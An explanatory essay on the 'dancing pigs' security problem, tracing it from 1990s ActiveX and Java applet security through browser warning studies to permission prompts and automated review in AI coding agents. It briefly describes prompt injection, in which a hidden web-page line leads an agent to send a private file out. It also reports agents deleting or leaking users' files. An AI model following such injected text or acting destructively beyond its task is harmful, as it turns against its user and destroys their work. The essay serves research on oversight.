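# The dancing pigs problem and the permissions users give AI agents

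## The 1999 remark and the dialog box it was about

The dancing pigs problem is the claim that computer users who want something will accept it, whatever security warning comes with it. The name comes from Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, who used to remark that people choosing between dancing pigs and security "will pick dancing pigs every time". Felten and Gary McGraw printed the line in 1999 in *Securing Java*, a book about the security of the Java programming language. Others have since repeated it mostly as a complaint about users, but McGraw and Felten were discussing how a web browser should treat programs written by strangers, and the remark was their reason for not leaving the matter to a dialog box. Much the same question now arises with AI agents, which run commands and send messages for a user and often stop to ask permission first.

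### Two ways to run a stranger's program

By the late 1990s, web pages could include small programs, such as animations or games, that the browser downloaded and ran on the visitor's computer. The visitor often knew nothing about a program's author, and a program with no limits on it could read files, delete them or send them elsewhere. The remark appears in "How Does Java Security Stack Up?", a section of *Securing Java* that compares how Microsoft's ActiveX and the Java sandbox handle this risk.

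ActiveX relied on code signing. Someone who wanted to vouch for an ActiveX program (a "control") computed a short fingerprint of the file, called a one-way hash, and signed it with a private cryptographic key. The control was sent with this signature and a certificate that tied the key to a name. When it arrived, Microsoft's Authenticode system examined the certificate to identify the signer, then compared the fingerprint with the file to check that nobody had altered the code since it was signed. If the user had already told the browser to always accept or always reject that signer, the browser followed that instruction. Otherwise, a dialog box appeared and the user had to decide immediately whether to accept the control.

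Once the user approved a control, nothing limited what it could do. McGraw and Felten call this a black-and-white model because the user either trusts a program completely or keeps it off the machine. If the user approved a hostile control even once, it could rewrite the security settings to let every later attack through.

The signature was also less helpful for the decision than it seemed. Neither of the two checks tests what the program will do. A signature identifies someone who vouches for the code, but the author, distributor and signer may all be different parties. McGraw and Felten make this point in Securing Java's *New Security Mechanisms in Sun's Java 2* and admit that they had themselves mistakenly said a signature shows who wrote the code. So a user who studied the dialog box carefully learned the signer's name but had to guess who wrote the program and what it would do.

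The Java sandbox made much less depend on the user's answer. The browser ran a Java program, or applet, inside an interpreter that restricted it. *Access Control*, a 2020 textbook chapter, says that in the original design the applet had no access to the local hard disk, or at most temporary access to one restricted directory, and could communicate only with the computer it had come from. Those limits applied regardless of who had written the applet or what the user thought of it. They also gave some protection against accidents, because even a flawed sandbox will probably stop a buggy applet from damaging important files. McGraw and Felten reason in Securing Java's *Trust* that if an untrusted applet can't do any harm, the user may as well have a look at it. A user with a good sandbox can therefore watch the dancing pigs without giving up security.

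The original sandbox limited what applets could do. They could not open files, for example, as a word processor needs to, and McGraw and Felten concede that working within the sandbox was "a pain" for programmers. Later versions of Java loosened it. In JDK 1.1, an applet with a recognized signature could run entirely outside the sandbox, which brought back the black-and-white model. Java 2 allowed partial trust. A policy could let any applet from one web address read and write files in a single directory and open network connections to a single domain, with the usual restrictions on everything else. A policy could also require a signature. For example, a company could let an applet use one internal database only if the system administrator had signed it.

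### What the authors were arguing for

McGraw and Felten make the dancing pigs remark while discussing the ActiveX dialog box. They write that most users will run cool-sounding code just to check it out, regardless of the risk, so demanding an instant security decision from them is a bad idea. Securing Java then endorses a warning from Felten's group at Princeton that a system that relies completely on human judgment is likely to do worse than one that combines judgment with technical enforcement, as the newer Java did.

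That argument is about where to put the controls, and it still leaves some decisions to the user. McGraw and Felten did not want to abolish signatures or questions. They even recommended that other Java systems copy Microsoft's security zones, which let people sort web sites into groups with different levels of trust. Their comparison comes from a book about Java, and they admit that it is somewhat apples and oranges, since ActiveX is a model for software components and Java is a language and a platform. But the argument applies to any system in which a single yes removes every limit.

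McGraw and Felten offer no measurements to support "every time", and they present the line as something Felten already said often. The wording varies even on the original page, where a caption has "the world" picking the pigs. The book's web site also carried a real dancing pigs applet to demonstrate digital signatures in Java.

Securing Java returns to dancing pigs when it discusses who should write the policy in Java 2. It says that letting users write it is a bad idea "since, as we know, users like dancing pigs", and that letting system administrators write it is also a bad idea because they are severely overworked. This is a joke about a real difficulty. Someone has to set the limits of an adjustable sandbox, and moving that decision from a dialog box to a settings file does not by itself mean that someone better suited will make it.

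### Schneier's version

In 2000 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote a longer version of the dancing pigs example in his book *Secrets and Lies*. *Java Security* (2006), a set of University of Virginia course notes, reprints the passage. A character called J. Random Websurfer clicks on a button that promises dancing pigs. If he gets a lecture on the dangers of applets instead, he will still want the pigs. Even if the warning says that the applet might ruin his computer, take his life savings and leave him unable to have children, he clicks OK "without even reading it", and half a minute later he has forgotten that there was a warning.

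Felten's line is about what users want, but Schneier's scene is at least as much about what they notice, and the two claims don't fit together very well. Someone who picks pigs over security has compared the two, however quickly, whereas Websurfer made no comparison because he never took in what the warning said. Its content makes no difference to him, which is why Schneier can make it absurd.

Judging by the 1999 book, the joke is Felten's, but people soon credited Schneier with it as well. In the comments under Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Interview on Salon* (2000), a reader quoted it on 31 August 2000 as one of the reasons to admire him. In *Q&A*, a CNET interview, Mills (2009) gave a version very close to Felten's as something Schneier "has been quoted as saying". A forum post, IWETHEY's *Practical Cryptography*, quotes a milder version from a later book by Schneier and Niels Ferguson,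 in which users choose the pigs "just about every time".

### Three explanations for the same click

A user who sees a warning and clicks OK may have understood the risk and wanted the program anyway. She may have seen so many warnings that she no longer reads them, or she may have read this one carefully but had no way to tell whether the program was safe. The click looks the same in each case, and McGraw and Felten's discussion contains material for all three explanations. The explanations differ in what would change her decision.

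If the cause is preference, raising the likely loss or making the safe option easier should lead some users to switch. Rewording the warning should do little, since they already know what is in it. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles and Mazurek (2018) used a simulated online bank account to study whether participants would choose two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Money depended on the decision, and the experimenters stated both the risk of a break-in and the benefit of the extra protection. They also timed the extra step and used an estimate of each participant's wage to convert that time into a cost. Past behaviour and knowledge of the costs explained much of the participants' decisions, and awareness of the risks and context explained less. The model accounted for about 61 percent of the variation.

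So people do respond to how burdensome security is, which is hard to reconcile with "every time". The influence of past behaviour is harder to explain by preference alone, because it suggests that people partly repeat what they did before. The experiment also made the choice easier by giving participants stated odds, which someone looking at an ActiveX dialog box did not have. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research later objected that users are never offered security, only advice.

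Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. If habituation is why users miss dangerous requests, they should miss more of them as requests repeat. A user who would catch a dangerous request if it came first that day should miss it if it came fiftieth, even with the same wording and the same money at risk. Asking less often should help, and so should making the rare dangerous request look different from the others. McGraw and Felten made part of this argument in Securing Java (1999), where they write that frequent decisions sap attention and lead to mistakes. They favoured grouping programs or permissions together so that users would make fewer and better decisions.

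According to *Access Control*, Windows showed confirmation boxes so often that people learned to click them away to get on with their work. Until 2006, users also needed administrator rights to install anything, so hundreds of millions of people had those rights, and a reflexive click could let in malicious code. *Psychology and Usability*, another chapter of the same textbook, recommends that dangerous actions such as installing software require a quite different sequence of steps from routine ones.

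The remaining possibility is that users cannot judge the request. If so, higher stakes would only make them more anxious, and with fewer prompts they would have more time for each one but would still be guessing. Clearer questions should help. *Reading this may harm your computer* (2014), a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, offers some support for this. It describes a study in which people ignored vague warnings and paid attention to concrete ones. But a concrete warning, such as one about the theft of bank details, is more frightening as well as clearer, so the preference explanation predicts the same result.

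A better test would keep the threatened loss constant and vary only the information that separates safe requests from dangerous ones. If users lack this information, providing it should make them refuse more of the dangerous requests and approve more of the safe ones. A warning that only scares them should make them refuse more of both.

Better wording cannot make every question clear. Even the most accurate ActiveX dialog box could only have reported that a certain party vouched for the control, because nobody involved had checked what it did. When that happens, either someone better placed has to make the decision or the user's answer has to matter less. Microsoft offered a kit that let a company's administrator decide for users by installing a list of permitted certificates and blocking the rest. The sandbox made the user's answer matter less by limiting what a program could do.

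The causes can work together. A user who can't tell good requests from bad will probably approve most of them, see nothing terrible happen, and stop reading them. After that, a clearer question may not help unless something also makes her look at it.

### AI agents and permission prompts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages, spend money or change files. The user sets a task in ordinary language. The model proposes an action, the software around it carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. Before some actions, the software shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the step. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get a downloaded project working, and the agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026)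 gives it as an example of a request that users cannot judge, because approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. To answer properly, the user would have to read the script.

This is close to the position of the ActiveX user, but worse in one respect. Authenticode at least gave the publisher's name, whereas *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most permission prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. The temptation to approve also comes from the user's own work instead of from dancing pigs, because the agent asks in the middle of a job the user wants done and a refusal may delay it.

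The agent can also end up following a stranger's instructions. The web pages, emails and files it reads as it works reach the model as text, just as the user's instructions do. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such content to turn the agent against its user. A web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells the agent to send a private file to an outside address. If the model follows it, the resulting request comes from a product the user chose, made by a company the user may have good reason to trust. Code signing doesn't prevent this, because the agent's software is exactly what its maker shipped. A sandbox that blocks connections to unknown addresses would still stop the agent from sending the file, whoever asked for it.

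## What studies of browser warnings found

Since 1999, researchers have paid people to take a risk, scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings, and recorded how browser users responded to millions of real warnings. Users heed most warnings of most kinds, so Felten's "every time" is not literally true. But some results come close to what he described, and they help to separate preference, habituation and inability to judge as explanations for a careless click.

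### Paying people to run an unknown program

The best evidence for preference comes from an experiment that paid people to take a risk. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, offered workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, money to download a program and run it for an hour. They did not tell workers what the program did, which was to run a timer and report some facts about the computer. Workers clicked through a consent form for a research project, but the project was fictitious and the download came from a privately registered address, so an attacker could have posted the same offer.

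The researchers paid one cent in the first week and raised the pay every week until it reached a dollar. Of the people who viewed the one-cent offer, 22 percent ran the program. The share hardly changed at five and ten cents, then rose to 36 percent at fifty cents and 43 percent at a dollar. These figures are minimums, since some firewalls would have kept the program from reporting back.

Half of the downloads requested administrator rights, which brought up a permission prompt on newer versions of Windows, but the request had no observable effect on how many people ran the program. Ignorance of the danger explains little of why people ran it, since around 70 percent of the 513 people who answered a survey afterwards understood that running unknown programs from the marketplace was dangerous. Those who had taken part for fifty cents or a dollar rated the danger higher, on average, than those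 who had taken part for less. The higher payments therefore seem to have attracted people who saw the risk and would ignore it for money.

Still, fewer than half of the viewers ran the program at any price, though some of the others may just have thought the job not worth their time. The comparison between prices is also imperfect because the dollar offer came last, when the task may already have built up a reputation. Workers on discussion forums rated the task as legitimate because the money arrived on time and their antivirus software did not flag the program. Neither fact shows that a program is safe, but these workers were at least trying to judge whether it was.

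In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed people a fake bank page with an animated bear, a closer match to actual dancing pigs. Many reloaded the page just to watch the animation again. Even here, preference doesn't fully explain how people responded, because two participants gave the animation, which they thought would take a lot of effort to copy, as a reason to trust the page.

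### Repetition and attention

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that people become habituated to warnings without deciding to ignore them. A person forms a mental model of a warning on first seeing it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with that model, and its response weakens if they match and recovers if they don't.

The brain-imaging study *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people through a working week. Every day the participants lay in a scanner and saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half of the warnings always looked the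 same, while the others were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed between showings, for example with a red background, an added symbol, a jiggle or a zoom.

Brain responses and eye movements both declined with repetition, within each day and across the week. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It declined less for the warnings that changed.

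Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on people's own phones because viewing 160 warnings a day inside a scanner is very different from ordinary computer use. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students each installed and ranked three Android apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to a credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and a little over a third of these included a forbidden permission.

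At the start, participants rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76 percent.

Inability to judge can't explain much of that decline, because the participants knew the rule and at the end still rated the forbidden permissions as far more worrying than the harmless ones. They may have learned that breaking the rule had no terrible consequences, but that was equally true in both groups. Since the groups differed only in how the warnings looked, attention is the most likely reason for the 21-point gap between them. Changing the warnings' appearance did not completely solve the problem, since that group also declined, by 11 points, and three weeks is too short to know whether the decline would have continued.

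### Counting real warnings

People in experiments know they have been set a task, and after one laboratory study of browser warnings, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this by counting what people did in their normal browsing. They drew on the usage statistics that Firefox and Chrome send to their makers if the user agrees, and recorded 25,405,944 warnings in mid-2013.

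They counted only full-page warnings that the user could dismiss. A malware warning meant that the site might infect the computer, and a phishing warning meant that it might be an imitation built to trick people into handing over passwords. An SSL warning meant that the browser could not confirm that it had a private connection to the right site, so someone on the network might be intercepting the traffic. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users dismissed in order to continue:

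| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Only the responses to Chrome's SSL warning resemble the dancing pigs problem. Users turned back at more than three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings. The Firefox SSL figure is less certain than the rest because it comes from users of a test version, and Akhawe and Felt recorded only 10,976 Firefox SSL warnings, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome.

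Clicking through a warning is not always a mistake. Malware and phishing warnings are almost never wrong, so ideally nobody would dismiss them. But SSL warnings often appear because a site's owner has misconfigured the site or let its certificate expire, and the browser usually can't distinguish these errors from an attack. Someone who continues to a familiar site with an expired certificate may well be right to do so.

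Akhawe and Felt also found signs that some users were thinking about the warnings. Chrome users continued past 81.8 percent of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, continuing past an SSL warning meant opening a second dialog, where a box that made the exception permanent was ticked by default. Users unticked it 21.3 percent of the time, apparently because they were willing to take the risk once but wanted to be warned again.

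Other users clicked through warnings too quickly to have read much, if anything. Almost half of those who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Users clicked the "Help me understand" button in only 1.6 percent of cases. They also dismissed the most common error fastest and most often, which is consistent with habituation.

The gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for SSL warnings is partly due to how often each browser showed them. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one badly configured site and visits a second one nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome. Repeated false alarms may also have taught Chrome users to pay less attention to the warnings.

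The design of the warning also affected how many people clicked through it. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed some Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning, and the click-through rate fell from 67.9 to 56.1 percent. Allowing for Firefox's second dialog, which they had not copied, they estimated that design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers. It was hard to guess which parts of the design mattered. Adding a picture of a policeman staring at the user did not reduce click-through. Getting past the copied warning took two steps, and 98 percent of the people who took the first also took the second.

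*Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) analysed almost 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. Users ignored 25.4 percent of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1 percent of warnings about sites they had not. In a survey, people explained that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. This guess is sensible but usually wrong, because attackers do break into reputable sites. These users may have read the warning properly and then trusted their own experience over it.

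Chrome could have brought the click-through rate to zero by removing the option to continue. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that a determined user might then turn off the protection altogether, or open the site in a browser that does not block it.

### The Chrome redesign

Google then rewrote the SSL warning that so many users dismissed. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, wanted users to understand the danger and make an informed decision. If that proved impossible, they wanted users at least to turn back.

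The old warning was about a certificate whose issuer the computer's operating system did not trust. The new one had the heading "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The option to return to safety was now a bright blue button, and anyone who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link.

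In the summer of 2014, Felt and colleagues randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different warnings. Users heeded 30.9 percent of the old warnings. New text raised this to 32.1 percent in the old layout and 58.3 percent in the new one. When the new warning went out in the ordinary version of Chrome that August, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent, and some months later it was still 61 percent.

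Nearly all of the improvement came with the new layout, although nobody tested that layout with the old text. If a less prominent link was enough to stop many users, they cannot have wanted to continue very badly. Some may not have found the link. Felt and colleagues worried about this and watched Chrome's help pages for complaints, but saw none. It probably also helped that most users saw at most one SSL warning a month. The students in the phone experiment saw several warnings a day, and their caution wore off within weeks.

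The redesign did much less to improve understanding. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 survey responses about the new text and the warnings of four browsers. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on the computer or have the email read by a hacker. The second answer is correct. With the new text, 49.2 percent chose it, about the same as random guessing would produce, compared with 37.7 percent with the old Chrome text.

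When the warning was about Bank of America's site, 65 percent of respondents thought a hacker could see everything on a list that included the documents on their own computer. Only 18 percent gave the intended answer, their bank statements. Respondents were right to rate an attack as more likely when paying bills than when watching films, because a bank's site is less likely to set off a false alarm.

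Millions more people a month were therefore turning back, often without knowing what the danger was. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so the rise from 37 to 62 percent may be largely people avoiding harmless sites. That is tolerable when the warning is rare and the user can go elsewhere. It would do much more harm if most permission requests were legitimate and each refusal stopped the user's work.

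### Herley's objection

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are often right to do so. He quotes the dancing pigs line and calls it unfair because "users are never offered security". They are offered more and more advice, which certainly takes effort to follow but only might reduce some risk. Although Schneier had done a good deal to spread the dancing pigs line, he wrote in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009) that Herley's paper "sounds like me".

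Herley's test for a piece of advice is simple. Suppose that following it lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and that a victim suffers harm H. The advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < Δp × H.

He applies this to the advice that people should inspect web addresses to avoid phishing. About 0.37 percent of users fell victim each year, and he supposes that each victim spent 10 hours, or 600 minutes, recovering. That averages 0.0037 × 600, or about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Inspecting addresses for one minute a day takes each user 365 minutes a year. Even if this prevented all phishing, users would spend 164 times as much time inspecting addresses as they now lose to phishing.

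The result is similar when measured in money. Herley counts 180 million online adults in the United States and values their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, one hour from each of them is worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day for a year is worth $15.9 billion. The time victims spend on clean-up is worth $96 million. Herley and a colleague had earlier estimated direct phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which banks usually refunded. Advice that took each user a minute a day would cost about a hundred times as much as the clean-up and direct losses combined.

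He was even more critical of SSL warnings. As far as he could determine, no certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. That is no longer true. Felt and colleagues cite SSL warnings that alerted people to real attacks on Facebook users in Syria and on Google and GitHub users in China.

Herley's argument fits part of the field data. Users mostly heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which are nearly always right, and were readier to dismiss SSL warnings, which are often false alarms. The argument fits the design experiments less well, because a jiggling warning or a bright blue button should make little difference to people who are weighing whether heeding a warning is worth the effort. Still, ignoring a lot of security advice may be sensible even for people who have never thought about it.

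The calculation also depends on the precaution being frequent and the harm being modest. Suppose a victim loses $10,000 and nobody refunds it, with the yearly risk still at 0.37 percent. The expected loss is then $37 a year, or about two and a half hours of the user's time at Herley's rate. This still would not justify a minute a day, which adds up to six hours a year. But if the user made only one risky decision a month, she could spend more than 12 minutes on each and still benefit, provided that the extra care prevented the loss. Herley says that designers should ask for a minute of users' time only when absolutely necessary.

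The average loss is a poor guide when a loss is irreversible. Herley complains that security experts dwell on the worst case while users care about the average one. His complaint is reasonable if a bank will refund the money. But someone who could lose her savings or the only copy of her work has good reason to spend more on protection than she would lose on average, as people do when they insure a house against fire.

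The user's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. A malicious program can make a computer part of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that criminals use to send spam or attack web sites, without the owner noticing. Christin and colleagues point out that people who run unknown programs for small payments can become a threat to everyone else on the network. For such a user, the dollar may be worth more than the risk to her own machine, in which case a more accurate warning about that risk would give her no reason to refuse.

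## Permission prompts in coding agents

A person using a coding agent may face a decision like the one in the ActiveX dialog box dozens of times a day. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published figures on what its users do. Claude Code reads and edits files in a user's folder and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start programs, delete files or send data over the internet.

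### What a prompt asks and how users avoid it

In Manual mode, which was the default until August 2026, Claude Code can read files in the project folder freely but needs the user's approval for most file edits, shell commands and visits to web pages. Anthropic's documentation page *Configure permissions* shows a typical prompt, with a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command itself (`npm test`). The user can approve the command, approve it and skip future prompts for `npm test`, approve it and switch to automated review, or refuse.

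Choosing not to be asked again creates a standing rule that allows a whole kind of action in advance. For shell commands, the rule is permanent within that project. Users can also write such rules by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active users of the terminal version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete or send files just as a shell command can, and Anthropic considers these interpreter rules practically equivalent to allowing everything.

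Users can also switch to a mode called `bypassPermissions`, which turns off nearly all the prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent has little of value to damage. A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode, and 62 percent of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62 percent counts someone who permanently allowed one test command the same as someone who used `bypassPermissions`. Some of the sessions started in that mode presumably ran on isolated machines, as Anthropic recommends.

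The AI news site The Decoder described an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after answering many, is unlikely to explain why newcomers turned off prompts they had barely seen, unless they had already tired of another agent's prompts. They may have wanted the work done faster. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead.

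### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it, because careful and careless users have nearly the same rate when few requests are dangerous. If 5 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses only those 5 and approves 99.5 percent, compared with 100 percent for someone who approves everything without looking.

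If users approve 97 percent of requests, they refuse 30 in 1,000. That is six times the number of dangerous requests in the example, but users could still have approved all 5 dangerous ones, because people also refuse requests for other reasons. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while only 34 percent said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

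Changes in the rate are no easier to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent for Claude Code. Users may have become more careless since then, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

Anthropic contrasts the 97 percent with users' responses to the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Users reject 39 percent of plans, so they evidently read some of what they see. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, even when the plan poses no danger. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts plans and previews of file changes among the most informative things that agents present for approval, and raw single-line commands among the least informative. Users' inability to judge what they are approving would therefore explain the contrast at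 least as well as habituation would.

To tell whether permission prompts protect users, researchers need to know what share of dangerous requests users refuse. They can't calculate that from usage data without first identifying which requests were dangerous.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic measured this share in an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt had its text replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

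Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic ran the same commands through automated review, in which a second model decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the tester and the model disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed |
|---|---|---|
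| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated review would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the automated review stopped alone. Testers refused about 5 percent of the commands the review missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5 percent, while the model's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce a decline like this, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

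Repetition within the session cannot explain why so few testers rejected the dangerous command at the start. About 83 percent of those who met it early approved it, so most of the commands would have gone through even if nobody's attention had declined. Some testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, since laboratory work shows that habituation carries over from one day to the next. Others may not have understood the command, though its danger was clear to the people who planted it. Or they may have wanted to finish a paid job and seen no reason to worry about a test machine.

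The students in Vance and colleagues' phone experiment knew exactly which permissions to refuse, and at first they rejected 87 percent of risky apps. Nobody told Anthropic's testers what to look for. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that people catch many more dangerous requests when they know they are supposed to look for them and can recognise them.

The setting could have distorted the result in either direction. People may take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. But these testers had none of their own work at stake, and they may have assumed, correctly, that approving was harmless. A programmer whose own database was at risk might refuse much more often.

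The 89 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many safe commands automated review blocks, since a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100 percent. Anthropic does not give that figure for the experiment. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, found at least one blocked action in about 10 percent of sessions, but that figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent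 of those with automated review.

These users did have something to lose, but nobody assigned them to a mode at random. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users follow that advice, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review work equally well. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged sessions with automated review three times as often as manual sessions, serious harm of this kind would be slightly more common under automated review when all sessions are counted.

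### Why developers approve

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents that destroyed or leaked users' files or had flaws that would let them do so. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information, with some reports in both groups.

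One of the paper's examples is a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user has asked it to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt shows dense shell code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement with `sed -i`, and searches the file for the old and new words. The user approves it and chooses not to be asked again about `sed -i`. This edit is harmless, but the user has to read shell code to know that. Because `sed -i` can rewrite other files too, the user has given a much broader permission than the task needed to avoid one more confusing prompt.

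The study concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. In that account, users approve carelessly because they can't judge what they are approving. But users can also allow too much because they want something that a protection blocks. One report describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

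Public reports show how such accidents happen but not how often, because few people post about a permission prompt that worked. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's own errors to 168, so user review was not the most common cause.

Salerno and colleagues conducted 18 interviews with software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said the requests had become so familiar that "I stopped caring".

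About 77 percent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 82 percent said they were more willing to approve when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. This selective approach makes sense if users can recognise a risky request at a glance, but that is difficult with a long shell command. The answers were also self-reported, by volunteers the researchers recruited through contacts and social media. Nearly half said they read carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The groups are different, but people may well overestimate their own care, or read carefully and still miss the danger.

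The survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September 2026, makes general carelessness a less convincing explanation, because many developers who carefully reviewed agents' code still often approved some types of action without close review. The survey covered seven types, such as reading passwords and other secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Of all respondents, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67 percent among the rest, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

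Developers who inspected diffs (lists of the exact changes to each file) were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. Another explanation may be that cautious people read both diffs and prompts.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the gap. Still, telling developers that agents can be dangerous seems unlikely to change much, because most of those who approve actions carelessly have already heard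 of such problems.

### Automated review by default

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In March 2026 it introduced automated review, which it calls auto mode, as a preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions altogether. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the next week for new sessions on those plans. By December, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on any plan.

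Users can still choose another mode. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores standing rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command, so those rules no longer exempt commands from review.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox that normally confines the agent to the current workspace and turns off network access, and a separate policy determines when it must ask the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (April 2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues announced an option that lets a separate agent, instead of the user, decide whether Codex may act outside the sandbox.

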